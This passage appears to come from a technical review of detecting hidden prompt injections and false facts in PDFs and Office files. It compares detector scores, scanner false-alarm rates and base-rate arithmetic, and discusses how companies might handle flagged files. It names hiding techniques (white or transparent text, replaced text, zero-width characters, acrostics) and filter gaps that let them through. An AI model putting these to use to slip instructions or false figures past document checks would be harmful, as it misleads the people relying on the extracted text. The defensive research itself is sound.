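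The test set had 973 files with hidden instructions and 1,946 harmless ones. The table gives each detector's F1.

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |
| Combined detector | File structure and text without the benchmark's markers | 0.960 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | File structure | 0.651 |
| Rule-based baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
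| Logistic regression | File structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's classifier | Extracted text | 0.390 |

Logistic regression did no better than a program that flagged every file, which would score 0.500. PromptGuard found only 25.2% of the files with hidden instructions.

The combined detector missed two of the 973 attacks and raised 78 false alarms, flagging 4% of the harmless files. Its accuracy was 95.9% on a smaller set that contained only the attacks and their matched copies. These figures imply that nearly all the false alarms involved matched copies, and that the detector flagged about 8% of those copies. It scored the altered file higher than its copy in all 973 pairs, but a company that receives a suspicious PDF has no matched copy to compare it with.

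The word-frequency model's perfect score was misleading. The program that generated the attacks had put a fixed marker around each hidden instruction so that the researchers could confirm it was there. These markers and other artificial phrases were among the words the model relied on most. The model could therefore identify an attack by its markers, which a real attacker's file wouldn't contain. The researchers had removed the markers from the text they gave the combined detector.

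A high benchmark score shows that something distinguishes the two groups of files, but not that the difference would exist outside the benchmark. In another check, the researchers retrained several detectors on randomly shuffled labels, and the combined detector's F1 fell to 0.500. The drop shows that the true labels were related to something in the files, but this check could not have exposed the shortcut, because a leftover marker would produce the same result. Researchers also need to examine which features a detector uses and test it on files from another source.

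In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier's score depends on the choice of test data. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The usual test uses part of each dataset for training and part for testing. On one model, this gave an AUC of 0.996, meaning the classifier would score a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. When Fomin kept each test dataset entirely out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the usual test overstated AUC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising the dataset.

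All the files in CrackedPDFs came from the same generator, so the dataset can't be used to test a detector on files from other sources. The researchers did hold out some attack families, with mixed results. For instructions hidden as acrostics, the combined detector scored the altered file above its copy only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers don't claim that the detector would work on ordinary PDFs from other sources, on scanned documents, or against attackers who adapt to it.

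### Scanning a PDF's structure

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that searches a PDF for structures that can make the page and the extracted text differ, such as replacement text, letters that the renderer never paints, layers that are switched off, and fonts without a character table. It doesn't look for particular wording. The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds on average for an academic paper, while drawing the pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same hardware.

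The scanner detected all 25 extraction gaps in the researchers' catalogue, but they had written its rules for those gaps, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect new ones. It also flagged five of seven samples from a separate open-source attack toolkit. The two it missed used metadata and zero-width characters, which it doesn't cover.

The scanner was run on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers to see how often ordinary files trigger the rules. The table shows the percentage flagged for each kind of gap. A finding is strong if the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

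| Kind of gap | Any finding: web | Any finding: papers | Strong finding: web | Strong finding: papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Hidden text | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Reading order | 1.53 | 3.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Font decoding | 0.24 | 6.81 | 0.24 | 6.81 |

Columns and tables cause many of the reading-order findings. Font findings are common in papers because TeX often produces files with fonts that lack a character table. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 of these font findings, and all were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to check further, not to block files on its own. Their peer reviewers objected that its fixed rules can't be adjusted to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

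OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor, applies similar rules but removes the suspicious text instead of reporting it. Of the tools Liu and Ming tested, it was the only one advertised as having a built-in filter for prompt injections. The filter closed three of the eleven hidden-text gaps: text shrunk almost to nothing, text with no height, and text on a switched-off layer. It missed the other eight, including white and transparent text, as well as one form of replaced text and two changes of reading order.

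How well a filter works can also depend on how much text is hidden. Kimi's file service removed most hidden paragraphs, but it often let through a few hidden characters on the same line as visible text. Those characters were enough to change the answer to a question about a reference code.

### Why most alarms can be false

Honest people use the same features as attackers. Li looked for these features in 2,229 Office files from a research collection of government documents and from national open-data portals.

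| Format | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| PowerPoint | Hidden slides | 1% |
| Word | Footers, which some extractors drop | 56% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel | Number formats that change the displayed value | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden worksheets | 6% |
| Excel | Hidden rows | 5% |

Company files may differ, but invisible content is common in PDFs too. Wermelinger (2025) calls it "omnipresent" in *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, and attributes it to metadata, scans with OCR text and accessibility features.

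Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 PDFs, one of which is malicious, and its scanner catches it but also flags 0.46% of the harmless ones. The 0.46% is Liu and Ming's rate for replaced text in web PDFs, and the one in 10,000 is an assumption. The scanner would flag the malicious file and about 46 harmless ones (9,999 × 0.0046), so about one in 47 flagged files would be malicious.

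In general, the probability that a flagged file is malicious is:

P(malicious | flagged) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of files that are malicious, r is the share of malicious files the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless files it flags. With p = 0.0001, r = 1 and f = 0.0046, about 2.1% of flagged files would be malicious. At PhantomLint's false-positive rate of 0.092%, about one flagged file in ten would be malicious. At the 6.81% rate for fonts in academic papers, about one in 680 would be.

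The same detector is more useful where attacks are common. Zhang and colleagues found deliberately hidden text in about 1% of CVs. If 1% of files were malicious, the scanner in the example would flag 100 malicious files and about 46 harmless ones in every 10,000, so roughly two-thirds of the files it flagged would be malicious.

Some false alarms, including several of Prism's, reveal a real difference between the page and the text. They are errors when the aim is to catch attackers, but they correctly identify documents that a model may misread.

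### False facts without instructions

Suppose the supplier's contract instead shows "30 days" on the page while the extractor returns "90 days". The extracted text contains no instruction, so a classifier trained to recognise instructions has nothing to detect. Li's altered audit report is just as hard to detect from its wording, because "unauthorized" is an ordinary word in an audit.

PhantomLint would probably miss the contract too, although it is able to detect the difference. It renders a block and reads it with OCR only if the wording already looks suspicious, and a payment deadline doesn't. Checking every block would remove this limitation, but it would take longer and cause more OCR errors.

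PhantomLint reports only words that are in the extracted text but missing from the picture. Even if it checked every block, it would miss visible text that the extractor had dropped, such as the pressure limit in Li's pump manual. It could also miss a clause in which the extractor had swapped the two parties, since both names would appear in the picture. To catch these errors, a detector would have to look for words missing from either version and compare the word order.

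A structure scanner can flag the contract because its rule for replaced text doesn't depend on the wording. Structure is less informative in a spreadsheet such as Li's budget, because honest authors also use its number format. Li concludes that a detector has to compare what the model receives with what a person sees.

### What to do with a flagged file

A company can use a fast scanner to choose files for a slower comparison. On 10,000 harmless web PDFs, Liu and Ming's rules would flag at most 271, based on the sum of the four rates in their table. If the times for academic papers also apply to web PDFs, the scan would take up to 50 minutes, and drawing and reading the flagged files would take about an hour and a half. Drawing and reading all 10,000 would take more than 55 hours. However, the comparison would never examine an attack that the scanner missed.

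If the comparison confirms a difference, the company can block the file. This works when the sender can easily supply another copy, but it is unfair to a sender who doesn't know about the hidden text, such as a job applicant who used someone else's template.

Cleaning only the flagged files, for example by giving the model page images without the text layer, lets the work continue. Most senders keep their notes and metadata, and the company runs the slow processing only on files that look suspicious. If a file is flagged by mistake, the user loses some hidden content but can still use the rest of the document.

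Showing both versions works well for false facts, because an employee who sees "30 days" on the page next to "90 days" in the extracted text can ask the supplier which is right. But if 46 of every 47 alerts are harmless, the employee may start dismissing them unread, and Murray warns that people stop using detectors that raise too many false alarms. Liu and Ming suggest that the software should eventually decide which differences are legitimate and block the others, but they haven't tested such a system.

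The company can also let the agent read the file but lower its permissions afterwards, as Saxton's system does with web pages. False alarms do less harm this way than with blocking, because the user still gets a summary of a harmless document. Lower permissions also limit the damage if the file contains a command that the detector didn't recognise. However, they don't correct a false amount in an invoice, so the agent could prepare the payment and an employee could check the amount on the page against the amount the model received before approving it.
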